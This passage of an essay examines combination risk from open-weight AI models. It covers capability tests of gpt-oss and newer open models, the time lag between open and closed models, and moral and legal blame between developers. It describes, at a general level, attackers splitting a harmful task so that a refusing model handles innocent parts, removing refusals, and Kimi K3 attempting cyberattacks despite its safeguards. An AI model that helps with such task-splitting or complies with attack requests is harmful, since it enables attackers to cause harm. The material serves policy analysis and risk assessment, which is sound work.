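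On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the specially trained version beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. On four further tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was generally the most capable open model, though on some tests the differences were within the margin of error. On most tests, at least one existing open model already came close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. Human experts were still much better at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

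The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity. It raised the score on professional-level hacking puzzles slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to complete a chain of steps, none of the models succeeded without hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge.

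Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what was already available. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. Their comparison probably overstates the gap between gpt-oss and the other open models, because only gpt-oss received the extra training. But they acknowledged that more data or better tools might have made gpt-oss more capable. They also warned that many small increases in capability could add up.

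No test paired gpt-oss with a second model. Wallace and colleagues cite the work of Jones and colleagues only to explain their own use of o3. For the biology tests, they removed o3's refusals and treated its scores as the most an attacker could get from a closed model, whether through jailbreaks or by dividing up the task. This approach counts combinations as part of what attackers could already do, but leaves out what gpt-oss itself might contribute to one.

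Using o3 as an upper limit is reasonable if the partner adds only a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A partner with a skill or tool that o3 lacked could make the pair more capable than o3. In biology, gpt-oss outperformed experts on one test and fell well short of them on another, so a partner that is strong where gpt-oss is weak might help more than average scores suggest.

The researchers came closest to testing a group of models when they had several copies of gpt-oss answer the same biology question and took the most common answer. This did not improve the scores, but copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses, so the result is weak evidence about how gpt-oss would perform with a different model. The researchers list combining gpt-oss with other language models among the methods that might have improved its performance.

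### How capable open-weight partners are now

The models in OpenAI's comparison are more than a year old. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on an index that combines many benchmarks and, for each day, found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open one. When it instead required the open model to score higher than the closed one, the average lag rose to six months.

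Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their most capable models, so the index leaves some of those models out.

In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models that were four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

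Open models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, at their developers' advertised prices. Lower costs let an attacker try more often, whether she uses one model or two.

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, that month. AISI tested it with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-protected company. Still, gpt-oss and o3 had both failed at simpler exercises of this kind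 in August 2025.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A model like this needs less help from another model than the weaker models in the 2024 experiments did, because it will attempt an attack and can sometimes complete it alone.

The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026), is that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. *Open-weight models* also reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. The estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened.

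Open-weight models lag closed ones by about half a year, which suggests that the protections of closed models last about that long. If a closed model would be useful to an unsafe model today, a similarly capable open one may well be available within months, and nobody will be able to withdraw it.

The lag also affects which pairs of models matter most. Since users can remove refusals, the most capable model that will comply with harmful requests is likely to be roughly as good as the best open-weight model at any given time. An open model that is safe only because it refuses adds little to an altered copy of itself. It could still help if it has a specialised skill, or if few people can run or alter the strongest open models. Otherwise, a closed model that is still ahead of the open ones will usually add the most to an unsafe open model.

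### Benefits to defenders and researchers

Open weights also help people trying to prevent harm. Organisations can run an open model without sending sensitive data to its developer, and adapt it to their work. AISI points out that they can also rely on a version that no company can change or discontinue. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study a model close to the best available.

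The forum post that estimated about 100,000 expected deaths a year from openly releasing models that help amateurs make biological weapons also tries to weigh these benefits. Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed about 30 million people. The author thinks open release would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate of 100,000 depends on a larger increase or on deadlier pandemics. The author puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open release would be as large.

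The author still thinks that releasing these models would probably do more good than harm, because they could help prevent a larger disaster later. The author puts the chance that AI systems will take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expects the gains in safety research and public awareness from release to lower it. Someone who thought a takeover very unlikely could accept the same estimate of deaths and oppose release. The case for release would also be weaker if researchers had better access to closed models, because they would need open ones less.

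Researchers may not need the largest open models either. One reader of the post objected that they had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and had mostly worked with much smaller ones, which become dangerous later. The reply was that some researchers already used medium-sized models and would probably move to larger ones. Even the author thinks the risks of open release would probably outweigh the benefits once models could greatly speed up AI research or spread and sustain themselves without human help. Until then, the author wants developers who release such models openly to at least keep virology out of the training data, a measure similar to the one O'Brien and colleagues tested.

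The estimate concerns models that can help amateurs make biological weapons without being combined with another model. A safe model could offer researchers and defenders many of the same benefits, while the harm it added would depend on what people combined it with. The case for releasing its weights is therefore stronger, unless a model that complements it is already available or likely to appear.

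## Is the developer of the safe model to blame?

If an attacker causes harm by combining a safe open-weight model with an unsafe one that another developer released without effective refusals, the attacker is to blame, and the unsafe model's developer probably is too. It is harder to say whether the safe model's developer is to blame. The safe model helped make the harm possible, but nobody would have objected to its release if the unsafe model had not existed.

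### The argument for excusing the developer

The case for excusing the first developer has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer of the safe model met a reasonable standard of care.
2. The harm would not have happened if another developer had met that standard too.
3. If people blamed both developers, the least careful developer could in effect veto everyone else's releases.
4. No developer should have such a veto.
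5. Therefore, of the two developers, only the one that fell short is to blame.

Parts of this argument appear in published defences of open models. The closest is *Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of the open-source software project Drupal. He holds model developers responsible for training and release, the builders of AI products for what their systems may do, and users for deliberate misuse. He points out that someone could run a fraudulent website on Drupal's code, and the project would not be responsible merely because the site used it. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares language models to hammers, which help or harm depending mostly on how people use them.

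Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, reject the related view that a company is liable for harm if its model's safety guarantees fail, and not otherwise.

Premises 3 and 4 are a reconstruction, but the argument needs something like them, because the first two premises allow that both developers are to blame, one more than the other. The worry behind premise 3 is that a single careless release could make every capable model dangerous when combined with the released one. Developers who had done nothing wrong until then would have to withhold their models or accept blame for any resulting harm.

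That worry is reasonable, but premise 3 overstates it. A driver who sees another car run a red light should brake if she can, and we would blame her if she didn't, but we wouldn't expect her to stay at home because some people run red lights. Similarly, a careless developer can give others a reason to run an extra test or take an extra precaution without gaining a veto over their releases. The premise holds only if releasing nothing is the careful developer's sole way to avoid blame.

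### Dividing the harm between two causes

If the attacker could replace neither model, both are but-for causes of the harm, so causation does not distinguish the two developers. In the flawed-code experiment by Jones and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, Llama 2 70B succeeded 3.3% of the time, and the pair succeeded 42.7% of the time. Assuming the pair succeeded whenever Llama would have succeeded alone, Opus was a but-for cause of about 92% of the pair's successes, and Llama of all of them.

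The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share out the gains from cooperation, is one way to divide the total. Each party's share is the average amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order. If Llama joins first, it adds 3.3 points and Opus adds the other 39.4. If Opus joins first, it adds nothing and Llama adds all 42.7. The average is 19.7 points for Opus, the safe model, and 23.0 for Llama, the unsafe one.

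It would be a mistake to read these figures as nearly equal blame. The calculation uses only success rates, so it would give the same answer if the safe model's developer had been reckless and the other careful. The shares also depend on which parties the analyst includes:

| Parties included | Each safe model | Unsafe model | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two models | 19.7 | 23.0 | Not included |
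| The two models and the user | 13.1 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| The unsafe model and two interchangeable safe models | 6.6 | 29.6 | Not included |

The second row adds a user, without whom the harm can't happen. She gets the same share as the unsafe model, although she is the only one who meant to do harm, and the safe model's share falls by a third. In the third row, a rival has also released a safe model that is just as useful to the attacker. The first safe model's share drops to a third of what it was and the unsafe model's share rises, though the developers of those two models have done nothing differently.

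Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an outcome came to depending on a particular act. They give the act a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote has a degree of 1, because switching it would change the result. In an election won 11–0, five other votes would have to switch first, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

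When an attacker needs both models, each release therefore has a degree of 1. Unlike Shapley shares, these degrees do not have to add up to a fixed total, so one developer's responsibility does not reduce the other's, but the existence of a substitute does. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, so Suzy's degree is 1/2 and Billy's is 0, provided we rule out far-fetched alternatives in which his perfectly aimed rock misses. If an attacker picked one of two equally good safe models, the chosen model's developer would have a degree of 1/2 and the other developer would have a degree of 0, even if both had taken the same care.

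Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame removes this element of luck. It is the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given her beliefs before she acted. They imagine a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which one. Only the person holding that rifle has any responsibility for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

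For example, suppose that before releasing its model, a developer estimates a 10% chance of a successful attack that could not happen without the model. It also estimates a 20% chance of a successful attack that uses the model but could have used one rival model instead. Its degree of blame might then be calculated as 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.2.

The developer's degree of blame depends on which beliefs we use to calculate it. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill patients with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 if we use his actual beliefs, but much higher if we use the beliefs he would have had after reading the medical literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. The difference matters a lot for AI developers because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they have an incentive not to look for misuse. A developer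 that discovers a kind of misuse it cannot prevent has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that enables that misuse. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could avoid blame by testing less.

These definitions leave out the agent's intentions and the other options open to the agent, and Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that moral judgement needs both. What people regard as normal also affects which events they call causes, so Halpern (2014) considers a refined definition that allows for this in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. It could explain why people are tempted to call the unsafe release the cause and treat the safe one as background. But this explanation only works if people agree on how a developer should behave.

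A standard of conduct has to provide that agreement by specifying what a developer should find out before release and how much it should be willing to spend or give up to prevent harm.

### What counts as reasonable care

Premise 1 assumes that developers have a standard to meet. Özcan and colleagues found that safety practices differ widely between developers and between countries, and that there is no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. The rules so far range from voluntary guidelines to laws in their early stages, such as the European Union's AI Act.

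The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends that, at a minimum, developers of open-weight models evaluate the risks before release, using the methods established for closed models and further tests that account for fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A developer could do all of this conscientiously without testing its model in combination with another.

Any standard for judging developers will change as the evidence does. Tse and colleagues built their risk framework around misuse and accidents, and left out the loss of human control over AI systems because they saw no substantial evidence that open weights made it worse. They plan to add it if such evidence appears. It would be unfair to blame a developer for missing a danger that nobody had described when it released its model. That no longer applies to combination risk, because Jones and colleagues published their experiments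 in 2024.

A developer also can't escape blame just by doing what its competitors do. If most of them skip a cheap test for a serious danger, skipping it is still careless. The argument for excusing the safe model's developer therefore needs a standard that people could defend on its merits, and the objections to the argument are largely about what that standard should include.

### When the unsafe partner was already available

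A critic might say that the safe model's developer knew anyone could already download an unsafe model. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, a developer with reasonable beliefs would have assigned a high probability to someone trying to combine the two, so the developer cannot claim ignorance.

The developer could reply that foreseeable misuse is not enough for blame, because somebody will try to misuse any capable model, just as somebody will misuse a chemistry textbook. If it were enough, every developer of a useful model would be to blame for something, however careful they had been.

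Both sides have a point, because developers can foresee harm to different degrees. *Responsibility follows control* mentions that many American states can hold a bar liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The brewery also knows that some people who drink its beer will drive home, but it doesn't see the individual customers. A developer that knows only that unsafe models exist is like the brewery, while one whose own tests show that its model makes a widely used unsafe model ten times as successful at a dangerous task is much closer to the bar.

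The seriousness of the harm also matters. The same increase in success might be tolerable for crude phishing emails but not for a biological weapon. So the objection shows that reasonable care includes finding out what a model adds to the unsafe ones most likely to be used with it, at least where the harm could be grave. A developer that never checked has not met the standard in premise 1. But the objection does not show that a developer is to blame just for releasing a capable model while unsafe ones are in circulation.

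### Who had the last chance to prevent the harm

People sometimes blame whoever had the last chance to stop a harm. If the unsafe model came out first, that would be the developer of the safe model, whose decision to release a complementary model made the dangerous combination possible. *Responsibility follows control*, which generally favours open release, accepts that publishing a model could be the last time anyone has meaningful control if the model makes mass-casualty harm much easier.

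But if the unsafe model came out second, then by the same reasoning, its developer would be to blame. Two identical pairs of releases would lead to opposite verdicts only because their dates differed. Timing deserves some weight, because the later developer can find out what is already available and test against it, while the earlier one can only guess what will be released. The date therefore affects what each developer should have known, but it has little moral importance beyond that. How a formal release rule should treat the order of release is a separate matter.

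The developer of a closed safe model can still act if an unsafe model later appears that could be combined with its own to cause harm, so it may be to blame for carrying on as before. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it after release, so it can't be blamed for failing to do so. But it chose to give up that power, and it owed more care before release because it would be unable to correct a mistake afterward.

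The user, rather than either developer, has the last chance to prevent the harm, and her choice is deliberate. Chockler and Halpern discuss an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré in which one man drops a lit cigarette near a forest. The fire is about to go out when a second man deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that only the second man caused the fire. On Chockler and Halpern's account, the first man is also a cause if the second would not have started a fire himself, but his degree of responsibility is only 1/2 and he may bear very little blame.

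The argument for excusing only the safe developer cannot rely on Hart and Honoré's answer that the attacker's deliberate act breaks the causal link between earlier acts and the harm. That answer would excuse the careless developer too, since its release also came before the attacker's choice. The argument depends on the difference in care between the two developers, which Hart and Honoré's answer makes irrelevant.

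### Who could have prevented it more cheaply

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) builds on an earlier definition in which blame depends on cost as well as cause. A person's blameworthiness for what she did, compared with some alternative, is δ × (N − c)/N, where δ is how much less likely she thought the bad outcome would be under the alternative, and c is how much more the alternative would have cost her. N is a number larger than any cost, and the smaller it is, the more a given cost excuses her.

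To apply this to the flawed-code figures, we assume that both developers knew the success rates and that withholding either model would have kept it from the attacker. Withholding the safe model would then have lowered the success rate by 39.4 points, and withholding the unsafe one by 42.7. We also have to invent the costs. With N at 100, we set the cost of withholding at 80 for the safe model's developer, because its model is widely useful, and at 10 for the unsafe model's developer. Their degrees of blameworthiness are then about 0.08 and 0.38. If we swap the two costs and leave the causal contributions unchanged, the first rises to 0.35 and the second falls to 0.09.

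Narayanan and Kapoor refer to the principle of the least cost avoider, which places the burden on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, whether or not that party behaved worst. The critic could argue that this is sometimes the safe developer. It may have more money and better researchers, and a closed developer can monitor its users. Better refusal training, the usual remedy for the unsafe model, may achieve little if that model has open weights.

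The developer can answer that the burden of a precaution includes what other people lose by it. Withholding a model that helps millions of people would be a large burden to impose to keep a few attackers from pairing it with an unsafe model, even if the developer itself lost little revenue. Narrower precautions, such as filtering the training data, are less burdensome. But filtering leaves in place the general skills that a weak unsafe model often lacks, so it may not prevent this kind of harm.

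The objection succeeds where the developer did not take an easy precaution that would have worked. That developer fell short of reasonable care, so premise 1 is false and the argument fails. The objection is weak where the only effective precaution was to withhold a very useful model, unless the possible harm was great enough to justify losing the model's benefits.

### When each model is safe by its own test

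The most damaging objection is to the word "safe", because the second developer's model need not be dangerous by itself either, and its developer need not have been careless. Llama 2 70B did so poorly on the flawed-code task by itself that its developer could argue it fell below any sensible capability threshold and needed no strong refusals. The developer could add that the harm required a far more capable model, which someone else had released.

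Each developer can then make the same argument about the other, since one model is safe because it refuses and the other because it lacks the capability. Premise 2 is false because both developers met the standard for their own models and the harm still happened. This gap in the standard is why Jones and colleagues called for new definitions of safety, and for developers to reassess their models whenever another developer releases a new one.

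Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that safety is not a property of a model, with a few exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. One of their examples is a phishing email that asks the reader to open an attachment. The email itself is ordinary and the malicious part is in the attachment, which the model isn't given, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, a would-be bioterrorist would ask mostly about general laboratory biology. They think testers should assume that a model can be misused and focus on finding out what attackers are newly able to do, while most defences belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

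Their essay came out in March 2024, before the combination experiments, but it fits them well. Opus could not have identified the purpose of a piece of ordinary code, because the malicious half of the task happened elsewhere.

Cullen (2024) objects in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the level of the model, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The evidence on data filtering supports this view. A model that never learned certain facts is less useful to someone who needs them, whatever the context. But what it contributes to a combination still depends on the other model. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim therefore seems right about the general skills in the Jones experiments, but too strong as a claim about everything a model can do.

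If, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, no model can be made proof against misuse, it seems hard to fault a developer for failing to make one. They still think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the burden that harmful uses place on everyone else, because developers profit from the good uses, though they know of no legal tool to enforce this. Such a duty does not require blame, since we can expect a company to contribute to defences against a danger it helped to create, even if it acted reasonably in creating it.

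The safe developer's one remaining good reply is that nobody can test a model against every other model, especially those that don't exist yet. Every developer would fail a standard that required it. Reasonable care could instead require a developer to consider, for the gravest kinds of harm, how its model might be combined with others that are already available or clearly on the way. A developer that did so, found little added risk and took the easy precautions would have a strong claim to be excused if an unforeseeable partner model appeared later. Showing only that its own model refuses harmful requests would not be enough.

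### The problem of many hands

If both developers can meet such a standard and serious harm still follows, it may be that neither did anything clearly wrong. Government decisions raise a similar difficulty, because many officials contribute to them and it is hard to hold any one official responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s, when large teams were already building software from parts that other people had written.

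Open-weight models fit that description, particularly when someone combines two of them. Casper and colleagues observe that the complicated supply chains of these models make it harder to find where intervention would help.

Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate the problem with 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, correctly concludes that his own restraint would make no difference, and overfishes. Judged individually, the fishermen bear almost no blame, though as a group they have killed all the fish. Developers of interchangeable safe models are in much the same position if each says that attackers would have used a competitor's model instead.

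Friedenberg and Halpern's solution is to assess the group first. How blameworthy it is depends on whether its members could have coordinated and how hard that would have been. Fishermen who overfish are quite blameworthy as a group if they could easily have agreed on a fine for it, but only slightly blameworthy if they have no common language. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members with the Shapley value, this time applied to blameworthiness instead of success rates. They show that it is the only method that distributes all the blame, ignores people's names, and gives more blame to someone who contributes more to the blame of every subgroup.

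In one of their examples, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill everyone wants. A member who could have changed her vote at a cost of 2,000 units has a degree of blame of about 0.07, while one who could have done so for 500 has about 0.12. A member who voted for the bill, but had the same beliefs and costs as the first, still has a degree of 0.02, because she might have put more pressure on the others. On this account, a developer that behaves well may bear a little blame for not trying to improve how others behave. AI developers have industry bodies through which they could agree on tests and share findings about dangerous pairs, so they can't plausibly claim that coordination is impossible. Coordination is harder when some of the developers are in rival countries or work anonymously.

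Some philosophers doubt that a group's blame can always be divided in this way. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who in 1968 compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and cannot be split among them. The comparison fits complementary models well, since most of the success in the flawed-code task came from combining the two models rather than from either one alone. Friedenberg and Halpern also acknowledge that they leave out how far each person departed from accepted norms, which is most of what the argument about the two developers concerns.

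### Users, hosts and people who remove safeguards

The user is most clearly to blame. She chose the goal, found the models and hid her purpose from at least one of them. But her guilt does not reduce anyone else's. A shopkeeper who carelessly leaves poison within reach of customers is no less careless if one of them uses it to commit murder. The Shapley calculation does not reflect this, because it divides a fixed total, so adding a guilty user shrinks the developers' shares.

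Some hosts, such as Hugging Face, distribute weights. *Responsibility follows control* makes them answerable for what they control, such as the information they display about a model's origin, their security checks on uploaded files and any limits on access. Other hosts run models for paying customers and can see what those customers ask for. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They argue that it is easier to recognise an abusive account from hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it comes in. A company that runs both the safe and the unsafe model for the same customer could see the whole plan, so it would have much less excuse for missing it than a company that sees only the innocent half.

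People who modify models may matter more than either kind of host. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) define a downstream developer as anyone, from an individual to a large corporation, who modifies another developer's model. Downstream developers can increase risk, sometimes unintentionally, by weakening a model's safeguards or making it more capable. Someone might improve a small model's programming skills for good reasons and also make it better able to use what a stronger model provides. They may also know too little about the original model to recognise the danger.

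If someone deliberately removes a model's refusals and publishes the result, that person is responsible for the failure in premise 2, and the original developers of both models may have been careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes. Williams and colleagues accept that original developers cannot predict every modification, but still expect that rules will have to require them to reduce the risks from modifications. They would also place duties directly on downstream developers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

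A fair test of the original developer's blame is whether it should have expected the modification. Few developers could have predicted an unusual technique that gives a weak model a new skill. But people remove refusals from open-weight models so regularly that a developer who relies on refusals to keep its model harmless has not taken reasonable care.

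## How does the law divide liability between two developers?

If an attacker used both models, the victim could sue both developers. She would have to prove that each had broken a legal duty and that the breach had led to her injury. Legal liability is narrower than moral blame, so a court might clear a developer that had behaved badly.

In the United States, she could try several kinds of claim. For negligence, she would have to show that a developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect in its product even if it was careful. For aiding and abetting, she would have to show that the developer knowingly helped the attacker.

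Judges developed the relevant rules in cases about pumps, power tools, guns and social media, so applying them to a pair of AI models requires an analogy. It is also unsettled whether weights that anyone can download count as a product.

### Harm from another company's product

In *O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012), the California Supreme Court decided when a manufacturer is liable for harm from another company's product. Crane's valves and Warren's pumps were part of the steam system on the Oriskany, a US aircraft carrier. Patrick O'Neil served on the ship from 1965 to 1967 and supervised the sailors who repaired this equipment. The repairs released dust from asbestos insulation, gaskets and packing. In 2004 he developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos, and died just over a year later.

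Neither Crane nor Warren had made the asbestos that O'Neil breathed in. Some of their equipment had contained asbestos parts when they sold it, at least 20 years before he came aboard, but the Navy had since replaced those with other companies' parts. His family argued that Crane and Warren should have warned him anyway, because they could foresee that the Navy would keep using asbestos with their equipment.

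The court ruled for the companies on both strict liability and negligence. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product "contributed substantially to the harm" or it "participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use". Foreseeing the harm is not enough to make a manufacturer liable. The valves and pumps could work without asbestos and did not themselves release the dust.

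Each exception comes from an earlier case. A worker named Tellez-Cordova developed lung disease after using power tools fitted with abrasive discs. According to his complaint, the discs were harmless until the tools spun them, and the tools had no use without the discs. An appeal court recognised that the tool makers had a duty to warn him. In the other case, a rotating shaft caught the arm of a factory worker named DeLeon while she was cleaning a large bin beneath it. The bin's manufacturer had designed it for that spot, and its designer had visited the factory without noticing the shaft. The appeal court refused to dismiss her claim, although neither the bin nor the shaft had a defect of its own.

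In the flawed-code experiment, most of the successes that Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B achieved together depended on Claude 3 Opus. A safe model that helps that much is quite unlike the valves. The California court also quoted a New York decision, *Rastelli v. Goodyear*, under which both manufacturers may have a duty to warn if two sound products become dangerous in combination. Taken literally, that describes two models that complement each other.

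However, the court stressed that the power tools had a single use, which inevitably produced harmful dust. A general-purpose model has many harmless uses. The court also thought it would be absurd to make match manufacturers warn about dynamite, even though someone may need a match to set it off. "Contributed substantially" must therefore mean more than being necessary to the harm. A general-purpose model seems closer to a match than to the power tools, so its developer would probably win. The developer's position would be weaker, and much like that of the bin's manufacturer, if it had promoted the combination, for instance by publishing software that connected its model to a particular uncensored one.

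*O'Neil* offers the unsafe model's developer less protection, because the victim's complaint would be about that developer's own model. The victim would argue that a model is defective if it helps with openly malicious requests. If the model was also weak, its developer could reply that it did little harm until someone combined it with a far more capable one. Each developer would then argue that the other made the dangerous product.

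The California Supreme Court had practical reasons for keeping the exceptions narrow. Manufacturers usually have no business relationship with the makers of products used alongside theirs, so they can't press those makers to improve safety or share the cost with them. To warn about every combination, manufacturers would have to become experts in other companies' products, and customers would get too many warnings to take any seriously. There can be many combinations. In a similar case the court cited, the evidence showed that the Navy had approved more than 60 types of packing.

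These reasons apply only partly to AI models. A safe model's developer cannot control a rival's model, and there are thousands of uncensored variants. But it can download the most popular ones and test them with its own model, which is much easier than tracking what a navy will buy over several decades.

The victim's best claim against the unsafe model's developer would be strict liability, but against the safe model's developer it would probably be negligence. California courts weigh several factors when deciding whether a company owed someone a duty of care, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to the company's conduct, how morally blameworthy that conduct was, how much a duty would burden the company and the community, and whether insurance is available. The connection was weak in O'Neil's case because he fell ill almost 40 years after working near the equipment,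 whereas an attack might come only weeks after a model's release. But an attacker intends harm, which nobody in O'Neil's case did, and the benefits of a widely used model would count heavily against a duty that meant withholding it.

### Products that need a dangerous partner

Seven years later, in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court was more willing to hold equipment makers responsible. The defendants had supplied pumps, blowers and turbines for three Navy ships. This time the equipment needed asbestos to work as intended, but the defendants often supplied it without any, and the Navy added the asbestos later. Two veterans who had served on the ships died of cancer, and their families sued the equipment makers because the asbestos manufacturers were bankrupt and the Navy was apparently immune.

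By six votes to three, the court held that a manufacturer has a duty to warn when three conditions hold:

- its product requires the addition of some part;
- it knows, or has reason to know, that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses; and
- it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

A product requires a part if the manufacturer tells buyers to add it, if the product comes with such a part and will need a similar replacement, or if the product would be useless without the part. The court, like the California court, rejected a broader rule based on foreseeability alone. It also rejected the manufacturers' claim that they could never be liable for parts they had not supplied. The lower court then had to reconsider the families' claims under the new test.

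The decision applies only in maritime law, which has traditionally given sailors special protection. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* contrasts it with the general rule in the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under that rule, suppliers usually have to warn only about the risks of their own products.

Neither developer would have a duty to warn under the *DeVries* test. The test applies only when a manufacturer's product requires the other part, and each model works without the other. The manufacturer must also have no reason to believe that users will realize the danger, but here the user is an attacker who knows what he is doing.

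Warnings are the wrong remedy for this kind of harm. The sailors could have worn masks if someone had warned them, but telling an attacker that two models are dangerous together would only give him the idea. His victims may never use either model, so a warning may not reach them. A victim would do better to argue that the developer should have designed the model differently, added a safeguard or kept the weights private.

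In his dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch made an argument close to the one for excusing the safe model's developer. He said that a product's manufacturer can usually avoid its risks most cheaply, and that making others share the duty to warn weakens the manufacturer's incentive to avoid those risks. He argued that the makers of safe products would then subsidise the makers of dangerous ones, and asked whether a company that sells hot dog buns would have to warn people about processed meat.

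His argument assumes that we can tell whose product is dangerous. That was easy with turbines and asbestos, but it is much harder when each model does little harm alone. The majority argued that equipment makers are often better placed to warn than parts makers, because equipment makers know what the finished product will be. When someone combines two models, that person may be the only one who knows what the finished product will be.

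### When a criminal comes in between

Unlike the Navy, which added asbestos to its ships for ordinary reasons, an attacker who combines two models commits a crime. Courts sometimes treat a crime as a "superseding cause" that ends the liability of anyone who acted earlier.

However, under the *Restatement of Torts*, someone else's crime does not protect a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its guests' doors unlocked can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because keeping burglars out is the main reason to lock the doors. The third edition of the *Restatement* adds that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's wrongdoing.

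The attacker's crime would not automatically clear either developer. A developer that ought to have made its model refuse requests for malware could hardly avoid liability just because the person who asked was a criminal. The victim would have a harder case against the safe model's developer, because she would have to show that reasonable care included guarding against the model's use in combination with an unsafe one, and not only against direct requests for help with a crime.

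In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a case about guns that reached Mexican drug cartels, the US Supreme Court ruled on whether the gun makers had aided and abetted illegal sales. Lawyers at the firm Paul, Weiss point out that the court could have ruled on whether the gun makers' conduct was closely enough connected to the cartels' violence. Because it did not, the decision gives little guidance on how far a criminal's choice protects a company whose product he used.

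### Knowing assistance

The leading recent case on aiding and abetting is *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for three social media companies. In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people at an Istanbul nightclub. Alassaf's family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a federal law that covers anyone who aids an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family said the companies had known for years that ISIS was using their services to recruit and raise money, and had profited from advertisements shown with its posts.

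The court worked from an earlier decision that set three requirements. Someone must have committed a wrongful act, the defendant must have been generally aware of its role in illegal activity, and it must have knowingly and substantially helped with that act. To judge how substantial the help was, courts consider factors such as its amount and duration, the defendant's state of mind and the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer. The less a defendant knew, the more it must have helped, and vice versa. Overall, the victim must show that the defendant participated consciously and culpably.

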